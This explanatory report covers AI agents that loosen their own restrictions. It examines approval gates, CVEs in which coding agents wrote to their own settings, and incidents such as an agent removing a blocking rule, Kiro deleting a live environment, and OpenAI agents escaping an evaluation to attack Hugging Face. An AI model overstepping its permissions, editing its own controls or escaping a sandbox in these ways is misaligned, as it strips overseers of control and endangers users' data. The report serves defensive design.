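In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The instruction "fix the backup" could lead to the same mistake. Auto mode is therefore weakest at judging task authority, which is what R's company needs the gate to do.

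Later tests found very different miss rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people may choose different modes for different work and a model graded the harm.

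Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice fits its results if reviewers see few requests and have time to investigate, but it would be poor advice if they had to approve firewall changes between dozens of routine prompts.

### The reviewer arithmetic

Suppose R's company receives 1,000 requests a day, of which five (0.5%) are harmful. A reviewer who catches 60% of the harmful requests will stop three a day and miss two.

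The reviews take a little over two hours at 8 seconds each, and more than nine hours at 33 seconds, the median for Hossain and colleagues' consequence summary. The reviewer will also reject some harmless requests. Yan's participants who reviewed everything stopped about 6% of the actions their task required. At that rate, the reviewer would wrongly reject roughly 59 requests a day.

Suppose a filter cuts the number of requests to 100 a day but still passes on all five harmful ones. If the reviewer still catches 60% of them, two get through each day. If the reviewer uses the extra time to catch 90%, an average of one gets through every two days. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers makes some improvement plausible, but no study shows a rise from 60% to 90%.

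The filter may also make mistakes. If it approves a share *f* of harmful requests by itself, and the reviewer misses a share *m* of the rest, then:

harmful requests that get through = 5 × [*f* + (1 − *f*) × *m*]

With *m* at 10%, the company does better than before as long as the filter approves less than a third of the harmful requests.

A second reviewer helps less than one might expect if both make the same mistakes. Suppose both must approve a request, and each misses 40% of the harmful ones. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

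share that both miss = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

| Arrangement | Harmful requests that get through each day |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, 1,000 requests, 60% caught | 2 |
| 100 requests, all five harmful ones included, 60% caught | 2 |
| 100 requests, all five harmful ones included, 90% caught | 0.5 |
| 100 requests, but the filter approves one harmful one, 90% of the rest caught | 1.4 |
| Two reviewers, 1,000 requests, unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | 0.8 |
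| Two reviewers, 1,000 requests, partly shared errors (ρ = 0.5) | 1.4 |
| Two reviewers, 1,000 requests, identical errors (ρ = 1) | 2 |

Anthropic's experiment gives a rough estimate of how much human approval adds to auto mode. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the human testers caught six of those, or 5%. They caught 15% of the commands that auto mode caught. Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

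Two reviewers who read the same misleading request are especially likely to make the same mistake. R's company would probably gain more by giving them different information. For example, one could examine the backup fault while the other asks the security team why the rule exists.

### What a reviewer needs to see

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that an uninformative approval prompt contributed in 31. A short command can run a long script, so a reviewer who understands every word of the prompt may still not know what the command will do.

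Hossain and colleagues propose that an approval request should repeat the user's original restriction, show the exact action, explain its combined effect with earlier steps, and link each claim to evidence. Participants approved 24.2% of unsafe requests with their summary, 32.5% with a full log containing the same facts, and 55.0% with an ordinary prompt. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the summary and the log could have been due to chance. Supplying the facts made a larger difference than how they were arranged.

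The summary helped least when a violation depended on several linked steps. In those cases, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. Both detailed displays also took more effort to use, and reviewers who used them approved slightly fewer harmless requests.

A policy change needs more explanation than a single action because approving it also approves later actions that nobody may review. For R's edit, the request could contain:

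| What the reviewer needs | R's edit |
|---|---|
| The original instruction | The engineer asked R to fix the backup and did not mention the firewall |
| The rule before the change | Traffic from the database server to the storage server is blocked; the security team added the rule last week |
| The rule after the change | All traffic between the two may pass, with no end date |
| Who benefits | The database server, including any program that runs on it |
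| Later actions it permits | Copying customer records to the storage server without further approval |
| What reversing it would achieve | It would close the connection but not recover data that had already left |

Software can produce much of this by comparing the current and proposed rules, as Progent's solver does for tool permissions. It cannot determine why the security team added a rule unless the team recorded the reason, so the request should name the rule's owner. The reviewer should also be able to choose a narrower change, such as opening one port for an hour.

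"Who benefits" is especially important when R asks P to restore R's permission, because R itself benefits. Showing the instruction beside the proposed grant can also expose a mismatch between them. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked it, but a person who saw only the role's name might have let it through.

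### When the agent writes the request

A well-designed form is of limited use if the agent fills it in. NHIMG's *What breaks when an AI agent can ask humans* objects that an agent can influence the person who is supposed to control it by presenting a policy change as a normal step in its work. For example, R could truthfully write "The backup has failed because this rule blocks the connection" and leave out the customer data.

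People supervising an agent seem to focus on the option it chooses. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), some participants looked only at the item the agent had selected and missed manipulative messages attached to other products. An agent that asks "Shall I delete this rule?" may similarly draw attention away from alternatives such as asking the network team.

One response is to keep the agent out of the approval process. NHIMG recommends reviewers who are not involved in the agent's task, and approvals with a fixed scope and expiry date. It warns that controls break down when work instructions and requests for exceptions arrive through the same chat or ticketing system. This is industry guidance, not a test result, but it fits R's case well because the engineer who wants the backup finished is not the best person to judge the security rule.

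The description can also come from a trusted record. Hossain and colleagues' system records the agent's calls and their effects, and ignores its account of what it did. Anthropic likewise removes Claude's messages from what the auto mode model reads. When Anthropic left those messages and the tool results in, the model did worse at catching overeager actions. This result supports the objection, although it concerns a model's judgment, not a person's.

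A trusted description can still be incomplete. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test, so the reviewer would never have seen about one in nine. R would also control when and how often to ask. If the company lets R reword and resubmit a rejected request, a tired reviewer may eventually accept it, so a refusal should apply to the change itself, however the request is worded.

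### Approving one agent's request to another

No published study appears to measure how well people judge requests that pass between agents. In all the experiments above, an agent asks a person about its own next action. Someone reviewing R's message to P would also have to work out whether the engineer's authority covers the request and what P might do with it.

Auto mode checks the tasks Claude hands to subagents at two points. The reviewing model can refuse the handover, and when the subagent finishes, the model checks the subagent's actions and can add a warning. Anthropic added the first check because, from inside the subagent, a task from the main agent looks like an instruction from the user. Anthropic gives no separate error rate for either check.

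*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, but its results come from a simulation with 125 coding actions. It leaves the case of one reviewer for many agents to future work, though it predicts that fatigue will be worse there. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees already found it impossible to tell what subagents were doing or what instructions they had.

VentureBeat's advice to have a person approve every delegation is therefore not supported by any measured detection rate. In the earlier example of a tree with 84 delegations, a reviewer would see more than 50 prompts in a single task. By the 50th prompt, Anthropic's testers were catching about one dangerous command in twenty.

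## Vulnerability records of agents that could write their own settings

An approval prompt is useful only if the agent cannot turn it off. Between July 2025 and June 2026, vendors and researchers disclosed five flaws in four coding agents that let the agent, or code running in its sandbox, write to settings that should have been protected. In every case, an attacker needed some way to influence the agent or its code. The vendors have fixed all five flaws.

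Each flaw has a CVE number, an identifier that vendors and databases both use. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, publish descriptions under these numbers.

| Product and record | Published | Class of flaw | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code, CVE-2025-53536 | 7 July 2025 | The agent could write to the code editor's settings | 3.22.6 |
| GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | 12 August 2025 | Command injection, linked to a writable settings file | Visual Studio 2022 17.14.12 |
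| Roo Code, CVE-2025-58372 | 5 September 2025 | Incorrect permissions on one kind of settings file | 3.26.0 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-25725 | 6 February 2026 | Trust-boundary violation, through a settings file that did not exist yet | 2.1.2 |
| AWS Kiro, CVE-2026-10591 | 2 June 2026 | Incorrect permissions on files that can trigger commands | 0.11 |

The official descriptions give the version that fixed each flaw but not how the fix works. Later records and documentation supply some of those details.

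### What each flaw made possible

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) classes a flaw in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, as command injection, where software wrongly treats input as a command. It does not mention settings, but the security company Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* attributes the flaw to Copilot's ability to change a project's settings file without the user's approval. Willison's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (2025) describes what seems to be the same flaw, in which planted instructions could make Copilot edit its own settings so that it stopped asking for approval.

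Roo Code is an agent that works inside a code editor. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53536* (2025), an attacker who could submit prompts to it could change the editor's settings and get code to run. The attack worked only if the user had let Roo Code write files without asking, a permission that in effect also let it run programs.

Two months later, Roo Code had a similar flaw. By then it protected the editor's usual settings folder, but NVD's *CVE-2025-58372 Detail* (2025) describes another kind of settings file that lacked the same protection. As before, the attack worked only if the attacker could influence the agent's prompts and the user had approved file writes in advance.

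The Claude Code flaw left a project's shared settings file unprotected if the file was missing at startup, although Claude Code did protect the user's personal settings file for the project. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail*, malicious code inside the sandbox could create the missing file and add entries that would run outside the sandbox after a restart. A malicious program run by the model could do this without any further action by the model.

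Kiro is a code editor from AWS with a built-in agent. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) confirms that Kiro's file-writing tool didn't sufficiently restrict writes to files that can make the editor run commands. An attacker's instructions could make the agent write to one of these files, and the commands could then run when somebody opened the folder. NVD's *CVE-2026-10591* describes the same flaw. AWS offered no workaround, so users had to upgrade.

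Only the Copilot flaw clearly let an agent switch off one of its own rules. The others mostly let an agent get around its rules by changing a setting that caused trusted software to run something the rules did not cover. The difference matters when choosing a fix, but either kind of change could give an attacker control of the user's machine.

In the Claude Code, Kiro and later Roo Code cases, the change took effect only when the user restarted the agent or reopened the project. If R had a flaw like this, someone supervising the backup repair might see R write an ordinary-looking file, and nothing harmful would happen until an engineer started R the next morning. A configuration digest could catch the change at startup only if it also covered settings files that did not exist when the company authorised R.

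### Lists of protected files

A developer can let an agent write anywhere in a folder except to certain protected files. Let *W* be the files the agent could otherwise write, including files it could create, and let *L* be the protected list. If *S* is the set of files that can loosen the agent's restrictions or make other software run code, the list works only if:

*S* ∩ *W* ⊆ *L*

Every dangerous file the agent can write to must therefore be on the list. Roo Code's September flaw arose because the list omitted one kind of file. Claude Code's protection failed because it did not cover a file that did not exist yet. OpenAI's promise to protect two Codex folders "if they exist" raises a similar concern.

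The list can also become out of date even if the agent doesn't change. If an editor's developer adds a new settings file, that file becomes a member of *S*, and the agent's developer has to notice and update *L*.

The list of files that need protection can be long. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's sandbox protects Claude Code's settings files, the folders it loads extra instructions and programs from, several editors' settings, the files a command shell reads at startup, and parts of git's configuration. If a protected settings file is a link to another file, the sandbox protects that file too. Users cannot exempt anything on the list without switching off file isolation completely, and a downloaded project's settings cannot switch off file isolation.

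The sandbox now also protects files that do not exist. On Linux, it puts an empty, read-only placeholder where the missing file would be while a command runs, and removes it afterwards. If the session is killed before then, the placeholder can remain and prevent Claude Code from saving the user's permission choices.

A longer list of protected files also interferes with more legitimate work. Git may need to replace a protected file when it merges two versions of a project, and the sandbox will stop it. Unless the company has disabled the option, Claude may offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox. The protection of the settings may then depend on whether a person or a model allows the retry.

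### Denying writes by default

The opposite approach is to forbid all writes except to an approved set of places, *A*. This works if none of the dangerous files is in an approved place:

*S* ∩ *A* = ∅

A missing entry is easier to notice in *A* than in *L*. If a developer leaves a necessary folder out of *A*, a tool stops working and a user will probably complain. With a settings file missing from *L*, everything appears to work until someone finds the gap.

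| Situation | List of protected files | Denial by default |
|---|---|---|
| An update adds a settings file outside the project | Unprotected until someone lists it | Protected |
| A settings file does not exist yet | Protected only if the list covers missing files | Protected, unless its folder is approved for writing |
| A settings file is inside the project folder | Protected if listed | Unprotected if the whole folder is approved |
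| A legitimate tool needs to write to a new folder | Usually works | Fails until someone approves the folder |

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the OpenClaw assistant in a sandbox that denies access by default. OpenClaw can write only to a working folder, a temporary folder, and a system device that discards whatever it receives. According to NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH* (2026), these limits are set when the sandbox is created, and the agent cannot change them while it runs.

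An approved folder can still contain sensitive files. NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls* describes a default in which the sandbox's account owns folders for credentials and identity. An administrator can lock these folders so that the account cannot read the stored secrets, add files or remove them.

Since AWS fixed the flaw in Kiro, the tool has moved towards denying actions by default. Kiro's *Agent Focus, Permissions, Custom Agents, and More* announces that version 1.0 replaces a list of forbidden commands with permission rules. According to Kiro, without further configuration the agent can read the project's files and run read-only git commands, but must ask before writing a file. This protects even settings files that nobody thought to list, as long as the user reads the prompt and has not chosen "always allow" for such writes.

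Neither approach is enough on its own for a coding agent whose settings are in the project folder, so the practical answer is to combine them. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, denies writes outside *A* and uses a protected list within it, so the condition becomes *S* ∩ *A* ⊆ *L*. The list can be shorter when *A* is smaller, so a company gains most by moving the agent's settings out of the project altogether.

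Denial by default also fails if the enforcement is faulty. Claude Code has had several other flaws of this kind:

- In February 2026, faulty checking of certain commands let attackers bypass its restrictions on writing files, according to OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws.
- In April, OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) described how links could lead to writes outside the project folder.
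- A flaw that Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.163 let an attacker overwrite files in the user's home folder, and code could then run outside the sandbox. GitLab notes that reliable use of this flaw required the user to download a malicious project and run Claude Code on it.

Even a correct rule restricts only the tools it covers. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and applies to shell commands, while its built-in file-editing tools follow separate permission rules. A company can instead run all of Claude Code inside a sandbox. But Anthropic says that this outer sandbox must let the program write to its own configuration folder. The company would therefore have to keep its most important restrictions elsewhere, such as in centrally managed settings that the agent's account cannot edit.

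### Other agents and trusted software

According to Willison, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found in 2025 that attackers could trick coding agents on the same machine into loosening each other's settings. An agent that protects only its own files does not prevent this. Its developer would also have to protect the settings of every other agent a user might install, including future ones. With four agents on one machine, each would have to protect the settings of the other three, making twelve combinations to maintain.

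In response, Willison resolved to run agents in a locked-down container. Each agent needs its own container, since two agents that share one may still be able to edit each other's files. Similarly, if R and P run under one account on one machine, R might be able to loosen P's settings without sending P a message. A delegation gate would not stop this because R would not be handing P a task.

Trusted software can create a similar gap even with only one agent. In September 2026, the head of Pillar Security wrote in SC Media that his team had presented seven case studies in which restricted coding agents got past their sandboxes through trusted software outside the sandbox. He argues that the security boundary must include every system that trusts or acts on an agent's output. Pillar is a security company and the article is an opinion column, but the Kiro and Roo Code records support his argument.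 In both products, the agent only had to write a file, and the editor then acted on it.

Companies can also create this gap by exempting tools from the sandbox. Anthropic warns that if a user exempts a tool from Claude Code's sandbox, and the tool takes its instructions from a project file, Claude can edit that file and then run the tool with the user's full access. Before exempting a backup tool for R, the company should therefore check whether R can write to the file that contains the tool's instructions.

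### How much the records can establish

The records show that these routes existed, that vendors closed them, and that the problem recurred across products from different companies. They are much weaker evidence of how often it occurs. The official categories vary so much that a search for only "incorrect permissions" would miss the Copilot and Claude Code flaws.

The number of records is also a poor way to compare products, because a product that attracts more researchers will probably have more records even if it is no less secure than its competitors. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) credits the discovery of Claude Code's February flaw to someone who reported it through HackerOne, a service that connects companies with security researchers. Claude Code's standard automatic updates delivered the fix, but users who updated manually were not protected until they installed it.

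Three of the records include an assessment of whether anyone had exploited the flaw. The entry was "none" for Copilot in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), for Claude Code in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* and for Kiro in GCVE (2026). This is mildly reassuring, but the Claude Code and Kiro assessments date from the day of publication, before most attackers could have used the information.

GitHub gave the Claude Code flaw a severity score of 7.7 out of 10 under the newest scoring system, while GitLab lists it as 8.8 under an older one. Both scores describe how serious an attack could be, not how many agents would change their settings during ordinary work.

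Vulnerability databases are also likely to miss cases where an agent acts without an attacker. Researchers usually report a flaw by showing how an outsider could exploit it, so it is unsurprising that all five records involve one. If R loosened its own settings to finish a backup, the company might treat this as a model error and never report it to a database. The experiments on unprompted behaviour are therefore better evidence than these records of what R might do, though there are few of them.

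R's firewall edit would probably not qualify for a CVE number, because the firewall would be working as designed. No software update would fix the problem, so the company would have to change R's permissions or add a gate.

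## Incidents, operators' reports and surveys

Only the organisations that run AI agents can provide evidence of agents using valid credentials to remove restrictions, and few have published any. The evidence for the best-known case, in which an agent rewrote a company's security policy, is a story told on stage at a conference. Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI have said more about their own incidents, but most of those involved agents getting past other kinds of limit.

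### Two stories from the RSAC keynote

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, described both incidents at the RSAC security conference in March 2026. According to VentureBeat, they happened at Fortune 50 companies. At one of them, an AI agent belonging to the company's chief executive was trying to fix a problem but lacked the permissions, so it removed the restriction. The company discovered the change by accident.

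The other company had a hundred agents working in Slack, a workplace messaging service. One agent found a fault in some code and posted a message about it. Another agent, Agent 12, then fixed the fault and committed the fix to the shared code. Nobody had approved the handover, and the team found out afterwards.

SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) tells both stories differently. In the first, the agent escaped its guardrails by rewriting a security policy that the company had "fed" to it. The article does not mention missing permissions or a problem the agent was trying to fix. In the Slack story, a single agent entered a company's channel and got past every security boundary. This version does not include the hundred agents or the code fix.

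The difference affects which defence would have helped. If a restriction blocked the agent, as VentureBeat reports, then some machine was enforcing it. Removing it closely resembles R's firewall edit, and a permission ceiling might have prevented it. But a company that "fed" an agent its policy may only have given it a document. Rewriting that document could have misled staff, but it would not have changed how any firewall or access service behaved, and giving the agent a read-only copy would have prevented it.

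VentureBeat's version also doesn't explain how an agent without permission to fix the problem had permission to change the policy. One possible explanation is that the agent worked for a chief executive. CrowdStrike's *AIDR*, a paper that promotes the company's security software, warns that an agent can run with all the access of the person who deployed it. The agent may have lacked a permission in one system while its owner's account could change the rules in another. This is a guess, since neither article describes the credentials.

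A recording of the keynote could settle some of this. RSAC's *The Crash Test is Over* (2026), the official listing, describes a twenty-minute talk on 24 March about "three critical failures happening now", but has no video link. Conference Intel's *The Crash Test is Over* (2026) links to a recording on YouTube. The page also has a short critique, labelled "AI review", which says customers told Kurtz the anecdotes at Davos, the annual business meeting in Switzerland. The review is a weak source, but if it is right, the stories had passed through at least two people before a journalist heard them.

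Neither article names the companies, the systems or the rule that changed, and neither cites a log. They do not report any damage, or how many similar agents ran without trouble. VentureBeat adds that every identity product launched at the conference "missed" both incidents. But the incidents took place before Kurtz described them, and the article does not indicate that either company used any of those products.

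Kurtz also has a commercial interest in the subject, because CrowdStrike sells tools that find the agents in a company's systems and monitor their permissions and behaviour. Its AI Kill Switch lets an administrator stop a rogue agent and cut off its network access, according to the company's announcement. It would not have helped in either story until somebody noticed what the agent had done.

The stories may still be true, since CrowdStrike has many large customers and is well placed to hear about such events. The AIDR paper describes another incident, in which a company asked an agent to share project files with colleagues. The agent used a public file-sharing service because that was the quickest way to finish, and the files became public. No attacker had taken over the agent. The paper does not name the company either, but the behaviour closely resembles what Anthropic calls overeager.

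The Slack story is easier to act on, because a company could require someone other than the author to review every commit. That rule would have stopped agent 12 whether or not anybody had approved the handover, as long as another agent could not act as the reviewer. The policy story is a good reason to check which agents can edit security policy, but it gives almost no evidence of how often they do so.

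### Microsoft's four failures

Microsoft's account of Azure SRE Agent is more useful because the company describes its own failures and how it responded. It had run the agent in production for a year. Four failures, none involving an attacker, led it to move the agent's tools into a separate microVM.

The failure closest to a policy change began when the agent's short-lived GitHub credential expired. The agent worked out how its harness obtained credentials, asked a researcher to complete a login, and saved the new credential for later use. The harness was meant to control what authority the agent received, so the agent had replaced the process that applied the rule without editing the rule itself.

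The researcher took part in this failure by logging in for the agent. They could have refused, but the request probably looked like an ordinary sign-in. Completing a login for an agent grants it authority, even if nobody has labelled the step as an approval.

The agent had no tool for reading a screenshot attached to an alert, so it sent a test image to a text-recognition website. Microsoft had instructed it in the prompt not to do this, but the network allowed it, and the agent could have sent a customer's data in the same way.

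The agent also found a credential that a customer had left in a code repository. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. Microsoft points out that the note came too late, because the credential had already spread to the agent's memory, investigation notes and sub-agents. A company that regularly replaces its credentials would not think to look in any of those places.

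The remaining failure was the virtual machine that the agent shut down after only three of its five safety checks.

| Failure | Would a sandbox have stopped it? | Would a gate have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obtained its own credential | Yes, with the harness outside the sandbox and a broker handling credentials | Only if the researcher had understood what the login would allow |
| The agent sent an image to a public website | Yes, by blocking the destination | Yes, if the gate covered outgoing data |
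| The agent memorised a customer's secret | No, because it had to read the repository to do its job | A delegation gate could have kept the secret from the sub-agents, but not from the agent's own memory |
| The agent shut down a virtual machine | No, because the agent was entitled to reach the machine | Yes, if the gate covered every route to a shutdown and required all five checks |

The secret is the hardest case, and Microsoft is testing a filter for tool results to address it. A delegation gate could apply a similar filter to messages between agents, but most gate designs check an agent's authority, not the contents of its message.

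Microsoft later closed two enforcement gaps that existing checks did not cover: an unguarded second channel and a tool server that expanded what it offered. Checking actions closer to where they take effect would cover the second channel, and requiring new approval whenever a tool changes would address the tool server. Stronger isolation of the agent would not necessarily have closed either gap.

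Microsoft now recommends that developers of agent platforms ask whether an operation reliably stops when evidence is missing, out of date or ambiguous. A platform that passed this test would stop R, which has no evidence of why the firewall rule exists.

Microsoft sells the agent and has an interest in presenting the redesign as a success, but it has little reason to invent embarrassing failures, so its descriptions of them are fairly credible. They do not show how often such failures occur, because Microsoft does not report how many tasks the agent ran or how many went wrong.

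### The Kiro outage and Amazon's explanation

In mid-December 2025, part of AWS stopped working for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let the Kiro agent change a system used by customers, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* attributes this account to four people familiar with the matter.

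Amazon rejects the newspaper's interpretation. It blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It says the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon also describes the effect as small, saying that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for analysing AWS spending, in one of two regions in mainland China, and that no customer contacted it about the outage.

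TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The two accounts could therefore both be true. A misconfigured role may have made the deletion possible, and Kiro may then have chosen to carry it out. Similarly, R can delete the firewall rule only because the company gave it too much access, but that access does not explain why R would delete the rule.

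Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that does not show that a person would have. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the press accounts include no figures to check this against.

AWS normally requires a second person to approve such changes. According to the Financial Times, the company treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them, with the same permissions, and the engineers did not need a second approval. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, so either an engineer approved the deletion or someone had configured Kiro not to ask. The second seems more likely, because a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

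AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Decoder considers this hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that user error was to blame. But peer review is a sensible precaution against both a misconfigured role and a poor decision to delete something, so the new rule does not settle the dispute.

The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, attributes that report to three employees. Amazon says the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Neither side explains what the tool did, so the case adds little evidence.

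A sandbox would have done little to protect Cost Explorer if the engineers had deliberately given Kiro access to the live system. The missing defence was a gate on the deletion. None of the accounts describes Kiro changing a permission or any other security rule. The outage is evidence that an agent may take a drastic action that its permissions allow, which is slightly different from removing a restriction.

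### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. The report found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

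Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, states that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. CRN's *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026) quotes Kurtz as saying in a later keynote that the agents had stolen credentials and held administrator access in several internal systems.

Nobody had ordered the attack. OpenAI attributes it to misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system pursues a goal in ways its developers did not intend. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. As in R's case, the agents were working on an assigned task and went beyond what anyone had authorised.

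These agents, however, were taking a hacking test, and testers often relax a model's usual safeguards in such tests to measure what it can do. A customer's repair agent would normally have a less aggressive task and more restrictions. The incident is therefore better evidence about containment than about how an ordinary business agent will behave.

Afifi-Sabet reports in *Quote of the day by CrowdStrike CEO George Kurtz* that containment failed through both configuration weaknesses and a previously unknown software flaw. A simple file rule is not enough against agents that can find and exploit flaws in their sandbox. A company that runs such agents needs a small attack surface, several independent barriers, and someone watching for attempts to get through them.

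The message board shows a weakness in delegation gates, which can check only the handovers that reach them. These agents created their own channel in an internal system meant for something else, and no delegation gate covered it. If R's company puts a gate between R and P, it also has to find every other place where R can write and P can read, such as a shared folder, a ticket or a log. The gate depends on the sandbox to close those places.

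Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI has conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have led to an earlier response.

Another problem at Hugging Face was interpreting the activity that its defences detected. Kurtz said that security tools recorded plenty of activity but did not raise enough alarms to page the administrators. He concluded that the company avoided worse damage because the agents' goal was limited, and that defenders need AI models as capable as their attackers' models. He launched such a product in the same speech.

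Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, concluded more modestly that powerful models still need deterministic security controls around them, meaning controls that give the same answer every time (eSecurity Planet, *CrowdStrike FalCon 2026*, 2026). Afifi-Sabet adds that misconfiguration or human error often lies behind stories of AI "going rogue". Both points fit the evidence better than Kurtz's does, since the agents exploited weaknesses that an administrator could in principle have fixed.

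OpenAI later reviewed what its models had done elsewhere. By 26 September it had warned more than 100 organisations that its models might have bypassed their security controls, impaired their services or affected their websites. Some agents had used exposed credentials, and others had changed public websites.

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged that their models reached real companies' systems during security tests. According to Tom's Guide, the three companies traced the incidents to test environments left connected to the internet by mistake. Meta's model changed another company's internal systems, but Meta said the model had not escaped from a sandbox. Irregular, the lab that ran the experiment in which an agent switched off a backup server's security software, was involved in the tests at all three companies.

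In those cases the network limit was not in force, so the agents did not have to get around it. Ordinary companies probably face this risk more often than a sophisticated escape. R's company could easily test for it by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside R's sandbox before each deployment.

### Noticing that a rule has changed

Unlike an outage, a policy change may go unnoticed. If R deletes the firewall rule, the backup succeeds and the engineer closes the ticket. The company has no reason to look at the firewall until something else goes wrong. Reports from deployed systems are therefore likely to miss many policy changes, so a scarcity of reports is weak evidence that such changes are rare.

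Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that companies should track what agents do instead of trying to infer their intentions. A monitor would record which file changed, which process changed it and which agent started the process, then compare this with the agent's normal behaviour. This avoids judging whether R meant well, but R repairs network faults and edits firewall rules quite often, so the fatal deletion might look normal.

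A simpler alert would probably help R's company more. The firewall could notify the security team whenever anyone changes one of its protected rules, which requires no record of normal behaviour and no judgement about R's motives. But the alert would not prevent the change, and customer data might leak before anyone read it.

VentureBeat compared security products from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks in March 2026. It found none with a dedicated feature for detecting that an agent had rewritten its own policy:

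- **Cisco** could detect unusual tool calls, but did not monitor direct changes to policy files on a computer.
- **CrowdStrike** recorded file changes and could have detected a policy edit, but had no specific rule for one.
- **Microsoft** could adjust access during an attack, which does not help when nobody recognises an attack.
- **Palo Alto Networks** tested agents for this behaviour before deployment, but did not check for it afterwards.

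VentureBeat also found that none of the four could follow a task from one agent to another. Cisco, for example, linked each agent to a human owner but did not record handovers between agents. Zaitsev's approach is to trace each agent back to a person and never give it more privileges than that person has, much like Microsoft's rule about callers.

The comparison is out of date in at least one respect, because in June CrowdStrike (2026) announced a product that authorises each agent action according to who owns the agent, who is calling it and the current risk. Checking who is calling might help if R calls P directly, but probably not if R posts a message in a shared channel.

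### What surveys say about adoption

Most published survey figures concern approval, monitoring and general governance. They do not show how many organisations sandbox their agents or track delegation, which could help to put these incidents in proportion. Many also come from companies that sell security products.

The most relevant survey is from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which asked 418 IT and security professionals in January what happens when an agent goes beyond its job. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* reports that 11% said they blocked the agent automatically, 38% waited for a person to approve the action, and 24% only logged it. The article does not name a sponsor for the survey.

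The 38% may have less protection than they think, because people in experiments approve many bad requests. All of these responses also require a company to recognise that an agent has gone beyond its job. R's firewall edit would look like part of R's job, so even a company in the most cautious 11% might allow it.

The most widely circulated figure comes from Gravitee, which sells software for managing the interfaces agents use. *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that 86% of agents in Gravitee's February survey of 919 organisations went into use without security approval. Woodruff heads an AI company and uses the figure to promote his own security framework.

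That wording may overstate the finding. OpenClaw AI, a website that lists figures from the same survey, states that 14.4% of agents went live with full security and IT approval. The remaining 85.6% would then include agents with partial approval as well as those with none. The website is a weak source, but 85.6% rounds to 86%, which suggests that the 86% figure is this remainder.

Woodruff also describes a "65-point governance gap". He seems to have taken the share of organisations that use agents (79%, from the consultancy PwC) and subtracted the share of agents with approval (14%). These are percentages of different things, from different surveys, so the difference does not measure anything.

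According to two other Gravitee figures listed in OpenClaw AI, 25.5% of deployed agents can create other agents and give them tasks, and 47.1% are actively monitored. If these are roughly right, delegation between agents is already common enough to need controls. The figures do not measure how many of those delegations pass through a gate.

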